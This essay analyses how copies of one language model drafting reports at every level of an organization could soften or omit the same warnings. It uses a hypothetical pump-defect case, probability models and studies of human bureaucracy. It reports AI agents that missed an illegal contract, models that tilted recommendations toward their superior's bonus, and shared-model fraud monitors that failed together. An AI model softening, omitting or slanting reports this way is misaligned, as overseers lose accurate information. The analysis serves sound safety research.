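# Correlated reporting bias when one AI model drafts the reports at every level of an organization

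## How a report climbs an organization, and the worry about one shared drafter

Correlated reporting bias is the tendency of several reporters in one organization to leave out or play down the same things. The people who run a large organization see very little of it directly, so they depend on reports, each of which condenses several others. When different people write those reports, their blind spots differ, and now and then someone passes on a fact that colleagues would have dropped. Many employees now draft and summarize with a large language model, a program that learned to write from vast amounts of text. If copies of one model draft the report at every level, they may omit or tone down the same facts each time, and perhaps nobody in the chain could notice.

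### A defect on its way to the top

A hypothetical company makes industrial pumps. An engineer at one of its plants finds hairline cracks in 6 of 200 valve housings from a new supplier. She thinks a cracked housing could burst in use and recommends that the plant stop shipments until someone has checked the rest. Her note goes to the plant manager, who reports to a division head, who reports to the vice president for operations. The vice president reports to the chief operating officer, who writes the chief executive's monthly briefing. Each of these four managers is a layer, meaning a level of the organization that receives reports from below and writes one for the level above.

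The plant manager writes that a small number of housings show cracks and that inspection is under way. The division head has eleven plants to cover and mentions a supplier quality issue at one of them. The vice president includes the issue in a list of matters under control. The chief operating officer has only one page and leaves it out. The chief executive reads an accurate statement that pump shipments are on schedule.

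Nobody in this chain lied. Some of the information was lost through softening, which means passing an item on in weaker or more favourable words. For example, a part that might burst became a quality issue. The rest was lost through selection, which means leaving an item out. The engineer's recommendation to stop shipments disappeared this way at the first layer. A reader can still ask about a softened item but won't know to ask about an omitted one.

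Reporting errors also differ in how consistent they are. If the plant manager forgets the cracks because a machine broke down that morning, he will probably remember a similar problem next month. Error that varies like this from case to case is noise. If he always describes trouble more mildly than the engineer does, he has a bias, which is error in the same direction each time.

Suppose the company's quality department also inspects housings and its director briefs the chief executive in person. The department is a parallel channel, a second route by which the same fact can reach the top. Its value depends on error correlation, written ρ, which measures how much two reporters tend to be wrong on the same cases. At ρ = 0, the quality director's errors are unrelated to the plant manager's, and she will often catch what he missed. At ρ = 1, they always miss the same warnings, so the second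 route adds nothing. Two people can share a bias and still have a low ρ. Both may prefer good news, but if one plays down supplier trouble and the other plays down injuries, they fail on different cases.

### What "the same model" means

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. Two copies of a model have identical weights but can still produce different reports, because they may receive different instructions or documents, have different tools, or differ by chance. A model picks its words by a weighted random draw, so even one copy can write two different summaries of the same note. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats each running instance of a design as a distinct agent with its own context.

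The copies do share everything in the weights, including the effects of post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's manner, its judgments and what it refuses. If post-training has left a model with a habit of describing trouble politely, every copy has that habit. Random sampling makes the drafts vary, and a manager who asks for five drafts instead of one can average out some of that variation, but this doesn't remove the habit.

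In a same-model hierarchy, copies of one language model, with different instructions and information, draft the report at every layer of an organization. In a mixed hierarchy, the layers have different models, different people, or both. People may still hold every post in a same-model hierarchy and sign what the model drafts. The pump company's plant manager, for example, may have held a cracked housing himself, and he can restore the engineer's recommendation before he signs, though he can also sign after only a glance. If AI alone fills the layers, nobody outside the model can make that correction.

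Hierarchies made up only of AI agents exist mostly in experiments. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) simulates a consultancy in which AI managers, specialists and interns email one another. In industry, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a task, but had not yet seen an organization deliberately link agents across several business functions.

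### How far organizations already share a drafter

Use by people is much further along, and leaders use AI most. Gallup, the polling company, reported in 2026 that among American employees whose organizations provide AI tools, 67% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week. The figure was 46% for individual contributors, who manage nobody, while managers (52%) and project managers (50%) fell in between. Gallup attributes part of the gap to desk work such as writing, planning and analysis, where the tools are useful. Across the whole American workforce, the share was 32% in August 2026, with 16% using AI daily, according to Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*. *Gallup poll AI use at work slows* lists drafting and summarizing among the common uses for employees in technology and finance.

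Some employers buy one vendor's assistant for nearly everyone. Microsoft said in October 2026 that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats for Copilot, its office assistant, had grown eightfold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. A Microsoft executive later said that Volkswagen was deploying 300,000 seats, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft's Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*. But two managers in the same firm may still get drafts from different models, because Copilot can choose a model automatically for routine requests and users can pick models from OpenAI or Anthropic for harder work.

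A firm can also narrow the choice of tools by rule. *When the Firm Becomes the Monoculture*, a blog post by elmerdata, describes a November 2025 memo in which Amazon recommended its own coding tool, Kiro, and declined to support additional outside tools. The blogger links the policy to later outages but concedes that this is a single case study and that excessive permissions contributed. The memo was about writing code rather than reports to management.

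All of these records measure adoption. Gallup counts how often people use AI, and Microsoft counts seats and users, but neither records which model drafted the plant manager's report or which one condensed it two layers up. It is plausible that some large firms are heading toward using the same model at every level, but nobody has yet documented such a hierarchy layer by layer.

### Three claims inside one worry

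The worry about a shared drafter joins three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One worry is that the copies' errors are biased in the same direction and so do not cancel. When people write the reports, an optimistic division head may sit above a gloomy plant manager, and their errors can partly offset each other. If one model tends to soften reports at all four layers, each layer after the first softens a report that has already been softened. This requires the model to have such a tendency, and the tendency to persist across copies with different instructions and documents. If the bias is steady, a chief executive can at least learn to correct for it, which the political economist Anthony Downs called counter-biasing.

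Another part of the worry is that the organization would have no dissenting reporter, a person or AI who reports a fact that the others leave out or play down. In the pump company, this might be a division head who once saw a housing burst and forwards the engineer's note in full. If the drafters are all copies of the same model, the argument goes, whatever leads one to drop the warning leads the next to drop it too. The argument is stronger when AI alone fills the layers than when a person reads and signs the reports, because that person can still object.

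The final claim is that human history offers no close precedent. Reid and colleagues nearly say this when they write that one flaw in a specification can repeat across many instances and produce correlated failures "with no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees". Their comparison covers only independently minded employees. Employees who fear the same boss, learned the same doctrine or fill in the same form are not independent in the relevant sense, so the comparison leaves open whether human institutions have ever built a filter as uniform as a shared model.

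### Monoculture collapse

The Gradient Institute, an Australian organization that studies AI risk, calls this danger "monoculture collapse" in its report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Agents that run on the same or a similar language model share biases and limitations, so they can fail together on the same input. The report describes a shared base model as the status quo, because making agents different costs money and gives up the convenience of standardization.

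Gradient Institute illustrates the risk with a fraud-detection system of five agents, including one that monitors transactions, one that scores risk and one that checks compliance. All five are variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents pass the transactions. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence, and the fraud continues until human auditors find it. The Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that shared failure looks exactly like successful corroboration, and that adding agents of the same kind cannot catch a flaw they all share. It also says that the idea was largely theoretical in mid-2025 and that measurements of correlated errors have since begun to support it.

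This example involves parallel checks on the same transactions, whereas the pump company's reports pass from one level to the next. The copy that drafts the chief operating officer's briefing works from the vice president's paragraph and never examines the cracks. If the paragraph omits the danger, even an independent model in that position could not report it. The 2025 report's account of cascading failures is closer to this case. In that account, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units as 105 thousand, and agents for purchasing, production and shipping each build on the number. The error spreads because each agent accepts what it receives, which agents with different weights might do just as readily. Reid and colleagues connect the two problems by arguing that a stage with the same blind spots as the one before it is less able to correct an error it receives.

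Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small real case consistent with the worry about a shared drafter. An agent called Claudius, a version of the company's Claude model, ran an office shop. Anthropic later put a second agent above it as chief executive, partly to stop it from giving away discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Neither agent objected to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Anthropic attributed the shared blind spots to the shared underlying model. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic describes no trial with a different model as chief executive, and many human managers are also unaware of the onion law.

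### The case for a firm of copies

Other writers expect copies to report better than people do. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a future Google in which copies of one AI executive replace all 30,000 middle managers. He notes that today's chief executive receives filtered reports and dashboards and can't absorb the full context of what hundreds of teams are doing. Much of that filtering serves the person who writes the report. Copies would have no careers to protect, so the principal-agent problem, in which an employee's aims differ from the employer's, would disappear inside the firm. The copies would exchange internal numerical states instead of prose, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and a central AI would learn from everything they had seen.

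Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he is writing about AI that can do basically anything a person can. His argument addresses two causes of filtering. Shared aims would deal with self-interest, but not with a habit of softening, which needs no motive. The limit on what a chief executive can take in would disappear only if copies stopped writing summaries for one another, so a pump company whose managers send each other model-drafted paragraphs gets no benefit. In a footnote, Patel allows that firms may want to keep communication in words or similar tokens because the bottleneck forces useful compression, which would still involve selecting what to pass on. He also foresees trouble between the firm and its shareholders, who would know roughly nothing about what an all-knowing management was doing.

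*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) partly agrees with him about motives. According to the paper, most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this is likely to change once agents act for different users and organizations.

### Whether roles keep the copies apart

There is also a case for treating copies as separate parties, much like employees. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that every agent works within a limited context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. Whatever a lower agent has read therefore becomes private information, and its supervisor usually can't see its reasoning either. Since agents may also acquire goals of their own, these gaps in information bring back the problem that Patel expects to vanish.

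At the pump company, private information gives the quality department's copy a different starting point from the plant manager's copy, which may lower ρ between those two channels. But along the single chain, it makes each layer more dependent on the one below. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating separation deliberately, using planners, executors and critics with common goals but opposing incentives. A critic whose job is to find what a draft omits might restore the engineer's warning, provided it can read her original note.

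*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested how much a model's assigned role alone can change its recommendations. Eight models received the same facts about a proposed investment, in 5,757 trials. Two sentences of the instructions varied, telling the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The chief executive stood to earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. When the forecast fell just short, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for those that reported to the auditor and 3.5 for those that reported to the board. In a comparison case where the spending could not affect the bonus, the shortfall made no detectable difference.

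So two sentences can make copies of one model behave differently, though only slightly. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065). The gap between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined was 4.2 points, which was significant (p = 0.027). Only five of the eight models responded to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive, and most of the eight were small or older models.

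For the pump company, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. The role tilted the advice toward the interest of whoever received it. In one trial that So and Imas print, the model calculated in its working notes that a cut would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not drive the decision. The recommendation that went to the chief executive contained neither point, although So and Imas caution that the two texts do not show why. If all four managers above the engineer would rather not hear about cracked housings, giving each copy of the model its own superior to serve could tilt all four reports in the same direction.

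## What probability theory says about errors that are shared

If four copies of a model all lean toward good news, the damage depends on whether they soften warnings or omit them. When every layer softens a report by the same proportion, the softening compounds. When layers omit warnings, four identical filters along a single chain lose fewer of them than four independent filters would, but a shared filter does harm when a company relies on several channels or on repeated reports. The worked figures for the pump company illustrate both effects with invented rates, so they don't measure any real model or firm.

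### How softening adds up

Suppose the cracked housings will delay a large order by 40 weeks, and managers at four successive levels each report a delay 10% shorter than the one they read. The chief executive then reads 40 × 0.9⁴ = 26.2 weeks, about a third less than the true delay. If two of the managers instead add 10%, the opposite biases nearly cancel, and the chief executive reads 40 × 0.9² × 1.1² = 39.2 weeks, regardless of the managers' order.

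Noise adds up too. Let σ² be the variance of one layer's random slip, meaning its average squared size, and let ρ be the error correlation between any two layers. If the slips simply add, the variance of the total after L layers is

Var = Lσ²(1 + (L − 1)ρ).

The Lσ² term is the variance the total error would have if the layers' errors were uncorrelated, and the rest comes from pairs of layers that tend to err in the same direction. With four layers and a typical error of 2 weeks in each, the typical total error is 4 weeks when the correlation ρ is 0, 6.3 weeks when it is 0.5 and 8 weeks when it is 1.

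This formula covers only the spread of the errors. If each layer trims exactly 2 weeks, the reported delay shrinks by 8 weeks at any value of ρ. A same-model hierarchy could have both problems, since the copies may share a tendency to trim and also make errors on the same unusual cases.

### Why a shared filter loses less along one chain

Now suppose each layer omits the warning with probability 0.2, rather than shortening the delay. If omissions at the four layers are independent, the warning reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

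If all four layers instead share the same filter, they would all drop the same warnings. The plant manager's draft still loses 20% of warnings, but the other three layers pass on everything that remains. A warning therefore reaches the top with probability 0.80.

By this measure, the same-model hierarchy does almost twice as well as the mixed one. The shared model could drop 59% of warnings and still match four independent managers who each drop 20%. Most discussions of monoculture concern parallel checks, and their conclusion doesn't hold for a single chain.

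The drawback is that more false alarms survive too. If each layer lets a false alarm through with probability 0.3, four independent layers pass 0.8% of them to the top and four identical layers pass 30%. A chief operating officer with one page to fill would have to fit them all in or cut some by another rule.

### Where sharing does its harm

Suppose three reporting chains (production, quality and customer service) can carry news of the cracks, and each has four layers. With independent filters, each chain fails with probability 0.59 and all three fail with probability 0.59³ = 0.21, so the news gets through at least one chain with probability 0.79. With one shared filter, adding chains leaves the probability at 0.80, because all three drop the same warnings.

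The chief executive is now about equally likely to miss a single month's warning in either organization, but the chances differ when the warning is repeated. Suppose the cracks persist and all three chains report on them every month for three months. If every filter decides independently each month, the chance that the chief executive never hears about them is 0.009. If a shared filter treats the same warning the same way every month, the chance stays at 0.2.

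| Chance that the warning reaches the top at least once (illustrative) | Independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, one month | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Three chains, one month | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Three chains, three months | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Both columns are extreme cases. A human manager who left the cracks out in March will often leave them out in April for the same reason, so the monthly decisions aren't independent. Copies of a model also won't agree perfectly.

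*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives a simple model of partly shared errors, in which all the agents in a group act as one with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. For the pump company at ρ = 0.5, a single chain has a 0.60 chance of delivering the warning in one month. Over three chains and three months, the chance that nobody at the top hears the warning is 0.10, about twelve times the figure for independent filters. Almost all of that chance comes from cases in which the filters act as one, so a fourth chain or a fourth month would barely reduce it.

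The contrast between chains and parallel channels doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that it holds in a standard model of organizations that the economists Sah and Stiglitz introduced in 1986. In this model, each member approves or rejects a proposal. Economists call the organization a hierarchy if everybody must approve and a polyarchy if one approval is enough (*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, 2026). A reporting chain is a hierarchy in this sense, because every layer has to pass the warning on, and a set of parallel channels is a polyarchy.

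In Li and Hai's version, each member has a score √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε, where W is shared by all members and ε is specific to each one, and a member approves when their score falls below a cutoff. If each member approves with probability p, then as ρ rises from 0 toward 1, the chance that all n members approve rises from pⁿ toward p, and the chance that at least one approves falls from 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ toward p. The higher chance of unanimous approval is a danger for Li and Hai, whose members are supposed to stop bad proposals, which correspond to the pump company's false alarms, but it is a benefit when a warning is true.

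In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, reach a similar conclusion about large numbers of agents. They treat a shared model as a source of common shocks, such as a bad update that hits every agent at once. Independent losses average out as a fleet of agents grows, but the common shock keeps the fleet's worst losses above some minimum, however many agents it has. The monograph is preliminary and its numerical settings are illustrative, so it supports the existence of this minimum but doesn't give its size.

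Nagaraj and Lee also show that buying different models may not remove the floor, because agents can respond to one another. If agents defer to their peers more when conditions worsen, a common factor appears even though every agent runs a different model and faces independent shocks. At the pump company, this could happen if the quality department's drafter always read the production report before writing its own, and followed it more closely in a bad quarter. Engineers have also seen separately written versions of a program fail together, so different origins don't guarantee independent errors in other technologies either.

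### How softening turns into omission

The reassuring 0.80 for a single chain assumes that each layer receives the warning in its original words, which rarely happens in real reports. If layers soften the warning as well as choose what to pass on, a later layer may drop the softened version even though it would have passed on the original.

Suppose the model at each layer rates the seriousness of every item on a ten-point scale, drops anything below 5, and rewrites the rest so that it reads 1.5 points lower. The engineer's note starts at 8. The plant manager's copy of the model lowers it to 6.5, and the division head's copy lowers it to 5. The vice president's copy keeps it, because 5 is not below the cutoff, and lowers it to 3.5. The chief operating officer's copy then drops it.

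Every copy behaved the same way, and none dropped an item that read as serious. Any one of them would have kept the engineer's original note. But the chain is far stricter than any single layer, because an item must start at 9.5 or more to get through all four. If incoming scores were spread evenly over the scale, one layer would drop half of the items and the chain would drop 95%.

In a mixed hierarchy where two layers each subtract 1.5 points and two each add 1.5, the cracks' rating would be back at its original 8 by the top. It would never fall below 5 on the way, even if both optimistic layers came first. So shared softening can reverse the advantage that shared selection has along a single chain. Letting the chief operating officer's copy read the engineer's note would help. Parallel chains wouldn't help if each had four layers of the same copies, because they would all weaken the warning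 at the same rate.

### The chance that somebody dissents

A dissenting reporter matters because one honest account may be enough. Suppose 20 people at the pump company know about the cracks, and each would report them plainly with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. If one shared disposition determines what all 20 do, either all of them report the cracks or none do, and the chance stays at 0.1.

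This gap is wider than any in the table, and it is the best numerical support for the worry about a shared drafter. But the calculation favors the people by assuming that all 20 have seen the cracks, that each can reach the chief executive, and that the chief executive would believe one person when the other 19 said nothing. Only four managers handle the engineer's note on its way up. Even if all four saw her original wording, the chance that at least one of them would insist on it is 0.34.

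The result also depends as much on the 0.1 as on the sharing. A model that reported plainly with probability 0.88 would match the 20 independent people on its own, and a more honest one would do better. An organization of copies therefore depends heavily on one probability, which could be very high or very low, whereas 20 unremarkable people give a fairly reliable result.

Partial independence recovers much of the loss. In Liu and colleagues' mixture, the chance that at least one of 20 reporters speaks up is 0.49 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.80 at ρ = 0.1. Other models with the same ρ would give different figures, because how often two reporters agree doesn't determine how often all 20 are silent.

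### Asking several copies and taking a vote

A company that distrusts a single draft might ask several copies of the model whether the cracks justify stopping shipments and go with the majority. The classic support for this is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of equally reliable voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is right more often than not and they vote independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

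If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of nine independent voters is wrong only 2% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' mixture with ρ = 0.5, the majority is wrong 11% of the time, and adding voters can't bring that below 10%. The minimum is ρ times one voter's error rate, because with probability ρ all the voters act as one, and the majority is then only as good as a single vote.

Li and Hai derive a floor from their own model, in which shared and private influences blend in every vote. With a very large committee, the majority is still wrong with probability

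Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is one member's chance of being right and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 this is about 12%. The two floors aren't strictly comparable, because Li and Hai's ρ describes the scores behind the votes and Liu and colleagues' describes whether the votes are right. But a cleverer voting rule doesn't get around the problem. Li and Hai prove that as long as members share some error on both good and bad proposals, every rule that looks only at the votes leaves some error behind, however large the committee.

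Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share of N voters who are right has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent voters would have p(1 − p)/N. A correlated group therefore carries as much information as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

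independent voters, and this can never exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied that formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their measured average correlation was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent voters. This last comparison matters most for a chief executive who is reassured by several matching reports.

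In Li and Hai's model, members share more of their errors on bad proposals than on good ones, and approval by every member can then be less reassuring than approval by most of them. If copies of an AI model tend to miss the same kind of danger, clean reports from every department might be a result of that shared error.

Some sales claims for multi-agent systems ignore these effects. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the vendor Lyzr in which up to 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, vote on every small task. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million. It also reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With that correlation, the equation in the paper's own proof, which has the same form as the mixture above, gives about 4,000 errors per million. The paper puts the highest tolerable correlation near 0.99, but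 solving the same equation for 13 agents gives about 0.00005. The paper does acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

### Stars, chains and trees

Organizations also pass up estimates that nobody votes on, such as the length of a delay. Liu and colleagues work out the error for three ways of organizing them. In a star, N reporters send their estimates straight to one reader, who averages them. Write v for the mean squared error of one estimate, ρ for the correlation between the reporters' errors, and c for the variance of the noise that a message picks up on the way. The error of the average is

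v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N + c/N.

As N grows, the message noise averages out, but the error levels off at ρv. If 20 plant managers each misjudge a delay by a typical 4 weeks and the messages add no noise, their average is off by about 0.9 weeks at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.5 it is off by 2.9 weeks, and with a million plant managers it would still be off by 2.8.

In a chain, one estimate passes through L steps and its error grows to v + Lc. Liu and colleagues assume that the noise at each step is independent, which is doubtful if copies of one model do the rewriting. Under the variance formula for random slips, noise with correlation ρ would add Lc(1 + (L − 1)ρ), which in a chain of four is up to four times as much as independent noise adds. Liu and colleagues also point out that a step that only passes an estimate along can preserve or degrade it but not improve it. The plant manager improves the report only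 by adding evidence, for instance from the housing he held.

No hierarchy could do better than a single reader who took in every original estimate, because summaries only discard information. This supports part of Dwarkesh Patel's argument for a firm of copies that share everything they have seen. His central AI would be the hub of a very large star network and lose nothing to summaries, but if the copies had misread their evidence in the same way, its error variance would still have a floor of ρv.

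Real readers have limits, so organizations use trees, in which each manager averages b reports and sends the result up. Liu and colleagues give the error at the next level as

v′ = av + c/b, with a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/b.

Each level multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds some noise. With five reports per manager, a is 0.2 when ρ = 0 and 0.6 when ρ = 0.5. After many levels the error settles at c/((b − 1)(1 − ρ)). If ρ and b stay fixed, this limit depends only on the message noise.

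That result understates the error in a hierarchy where every level uses the same model. Take 25 plants in five divisions, with v = 16, ρ = 0.5 and no message noise. Applying the tree formula over two levels gives an error of 5.8. But averaging five averages of five is the same as averaging all 25 directly, for which the star formula gives 8.3. The results differ because the tree formula uses the same ρ at every level. If all 25 plants share one error, the correlation between division averages is 0.83, higher than the 0.5 between individual plants. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may change with depth, but hold it constant to keep the mathematics manageable. The star formula's floor is therefore a safer guide to the error when copies of one model draft the reports.

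All three formulas assume that reporters are right on average, so they don't account for the consistent softening that first raised the worry about a shared drafter. If every copy trims 4 weeks from the delay, the average of any number of their reports is 4 weeks too short, even at ρ = 0.

The evidence behind the model is also thin. Liu and colleagues checked it only with a computer simulation, and only in its yes-or-no form, where groups of five vote and pass the result up a deep tree. The simulated messages flipped one time in five. The theory predicts a threshold at a ρ of about 0.24 under these conditions. Below it, a faint but correct signal grows stronger as it moves up the tree, and above it the signal fades until the result at the top is no better than chance. About 50,000 random trials matched the prediction, but the simulated agents followed the paper's own assumptions, so the match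 confirms the algebra without showing whether language models behave this way.

### Whether a uniform bias is easier to correct

A defender of the shared drafter can argue that a consistent bias is easier to correct. In the softening example, a chief executive who knows that each of four layers cuts delays by 10% can divide 26.2 by 0.9⁴ and recover the 40 weeks. This correction isn't possible with human managers if each is equally likely to trim 10% or add 10% and the chief executive doesn't know which of them does what. The reported figure could then be anything from 26.2 to 58.6 weeks, and only 6 of the 16 possible arrangements give the nearly correct 39.2. It would also be awkward to test a division head with invented cases, but a firm can do this with its model to measure how much it softens them.

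This argument is good when the softening is known and stable, but it weakens quickly when either condition fails. Suppose the copies cut routine delays by 10% per layer but alarming ones by 30%. The 40-week delay arrives as 9.6 weeks, and the usual correction turns it into 14.6. That looks like a routine delay, and the chief executive cannot tell from the figure that the other rate applied. Or suppose a new version of the model cuts 15% where the old one cut 10%. All four layers change on the same day, and the old correction gives 31.8 weeks for the same 40-week delay. If only one of four human managers changed by that much, it would give 37.8.

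Bias in wording is harder to correct than bias in numbers, which can sometimes be divided out. If a draft describes a part that might burst as a "quality issue", readers can't recover the risk of bursting from that phrase, especially if the same model would also use it for a misprinted label.

When the model omits a warning, the reader has nothing to correct. A chief executive who knows that the model drops 20% of warnings, and who receives 40 in a year, can reasonably guess that there were 50. That may be reason enough to order an inspection, but it doesn't show that one of the missing ten concerned valve housings, or which plant to visit. To learn that, somebody has to read the engineers' notes or hear from a person who has.

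## Studies of human reporters and the insiders who report honestly

The case against a shared drafter depends on two assumptions, that human managers' biases partly cancel and that a few managers speak up when the rest don't. Biases can cancel only if they run in opposite directions, but the second assumption holds as long as some people are much more candid than others.

If four managers at the pump company trim the 40-week delay by 0%, 5%, 15% and 20% in turn, the chief executive reads 25.8 weeks, about the same as the 26.2 weeks that result when each trims 10%. The managers in the first case differ a great deal and one is perfectly honest, but the figure is no more accurate because nobody overstates the delay to offset the trimming.

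### Why officials distort what they pass up

The standard account of distortion in hierarchies is Anthony Downs's *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). Downs assumes that officials serve their own interests at least part of the time. He concludes that they inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from layer to layer. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions.

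Downs also sorts officials by what they want. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want security and an easy life. Zealots are loyal to one narrow policy, advocates to a whole department or organization, and statesmen to society at large. At the pump company, a climber who runs the plant has reason to hide the cracked housings. An advocate in the quality department has reason to stress them, since defects justify hiring inspectors, and a zealot who had opposed the new supplier would put them on the first page of the report. These varied motives are a good theoretical reason to expect human biases to differ in direction.

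But Downs also describes pressures toward sameness. An organization runs more efficiently when its members share goals, so it recruits selectively and promotes an ideology. Senior officials also prize personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates, partly because they need people who will keep embarrassing matters quiet. The 1964 paper condenses a manuscript of about 180,000 words into a few pages and lists its hypotheses without supporting evidence, so it can't show which pressure is stronger.

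Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US foreign service, reached a similar view in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He called the problem "whispering down the lane". According to Econlib's guide to his work, Tullock expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Messages can be distorted without any bad motive, but bad motives make the distortion worse. Government supervisors can't judge an employee by profit, so they fall back on flattery, seniority and popularity, and employees learn to hold their supervisors' opinions.

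Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* extends the argument to experts whose advice passes through several layers of summary. Its author, who teaches in Louisiana, once described a severe snowstorm to his students as a "hurricane with snow". They understood that he meant its severity, but someone further along a chain might take the phrase literally. According to the essay, organizations accept such losses because a large bureaucracy gathers more information than any one person could, even though it passes the information on less reliably. A same-model hierarchy should therefore be compared with a human hierarchy that already loses information.

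### Counter-biasing and other remedies

Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, thought Tullock had overestimated the damage, because superiors expect distortion and correct for it, which Downs called counter-biasing. A general remembers how he embellished his own reports as a lieutenant. A vice president at the pump company who once ran a plant might read "a small number of housings" and immediately ask how many. A vice president who had only ever signed drafts written by a model would have no memory of embellishing reports to draw on.

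Counter-biasing can also do harm. A superior who adds 10% to every reported delay turns an honest 40 weeks into 44, which punishes the one manager who didn't understate the delay. It also becomes harder to learn each subordinate's habits as the number of layers grows.

There is some fairly direct experimental evidence that human biases can offset each other. In *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961) gave students the same sets of figures, labelled sometimes as costs and sometimes as sales. The students estimated costs high and sales low. In a second experiment, some members of small teams had an incentive to slant their estimates, but the teams' results were not clearly worse, apparently because members allowed for one another's slant. But the teams were estimating numbers and got regular practice, whereas a division head may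 be seeing a problem like a cracked housing for the first time.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Krishna and Morgan model a decision maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn, each with a stake in the outcome. They find that consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but is never better than relying on one if they are biased in the same direction.

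Downs also defends overlapping channels and ways of bypassing middle layers in his 1964 paper. These look wasteful but let leaders find out how much the official channel distorts. In his book, he adds that an organization can remove layers or put messages into forms that are hard to slant. For example, the pump company could require every report to state the number of cracked housings and the number inspected. Tullock favored unannounced checks on subordinates' work. A company whose managers draft with one model can still use all of these methods, provided that the second channel doesn't pass through a summary written by another copy of the model.

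### What subordinates hold back

Field studies give a better idea of the direction in which people bias their reports. William Read (1962), in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, studied 52 pairs of managers and their superiors in three large companies. He compared how difficult the two members of each pair said the subordinate's work problems were, and treated close agreement as a sign that the subordinate had reported accurately. The managers who most wanted promotion tended to agree least with their superiors. The link was weaker where the subordinate trusted the superior, but ambitious managers still appeared to withhold information. Agreement is an indirect measure of accuracy, since a superior may also misjudge a problem by not listening.

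Roberts and O'Reilly (1974), in *Failures in Upward Communication in Organizations*, used questionnaires to test three possible causes of these failures: low trust in the superior, the superior's influence over the subordinate's career, and the subordinate's ambition. Trust had the strongest relationship with openness. In their laboratory experiments, published as *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), participants chose which items to pass on. Senders who distrusted the receiver tended to suppress information that reflected badly on themselves, even when it was important.

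Silence is common even among people who think an issue matters. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 34 of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of looking like a troublemaker or complainer. The sample is small, and we can't infer from a single remembered occasion how often people stay silent.

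Human reporters vary mostly in how much they withhold, and trust and ambition explain some of the variation. An ambitious division head withholds more than a contented one, and neither has much reason to exaggerate trouble at his own plants.

Subordinates share a wish to please whoever controls their careers, which is a serious objection to the idea that a mixed hierarchy corrects itself. Four managers in one chain may all want to please the same chief executive. Even people without a career at stake dislike carrying bad news. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970) reports an experiment in which participants had to tell a fellow student to phone home for news. They were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad. At the extreme, fear of the same leadership can lead officials across a whole country to falsify their harvest reports.

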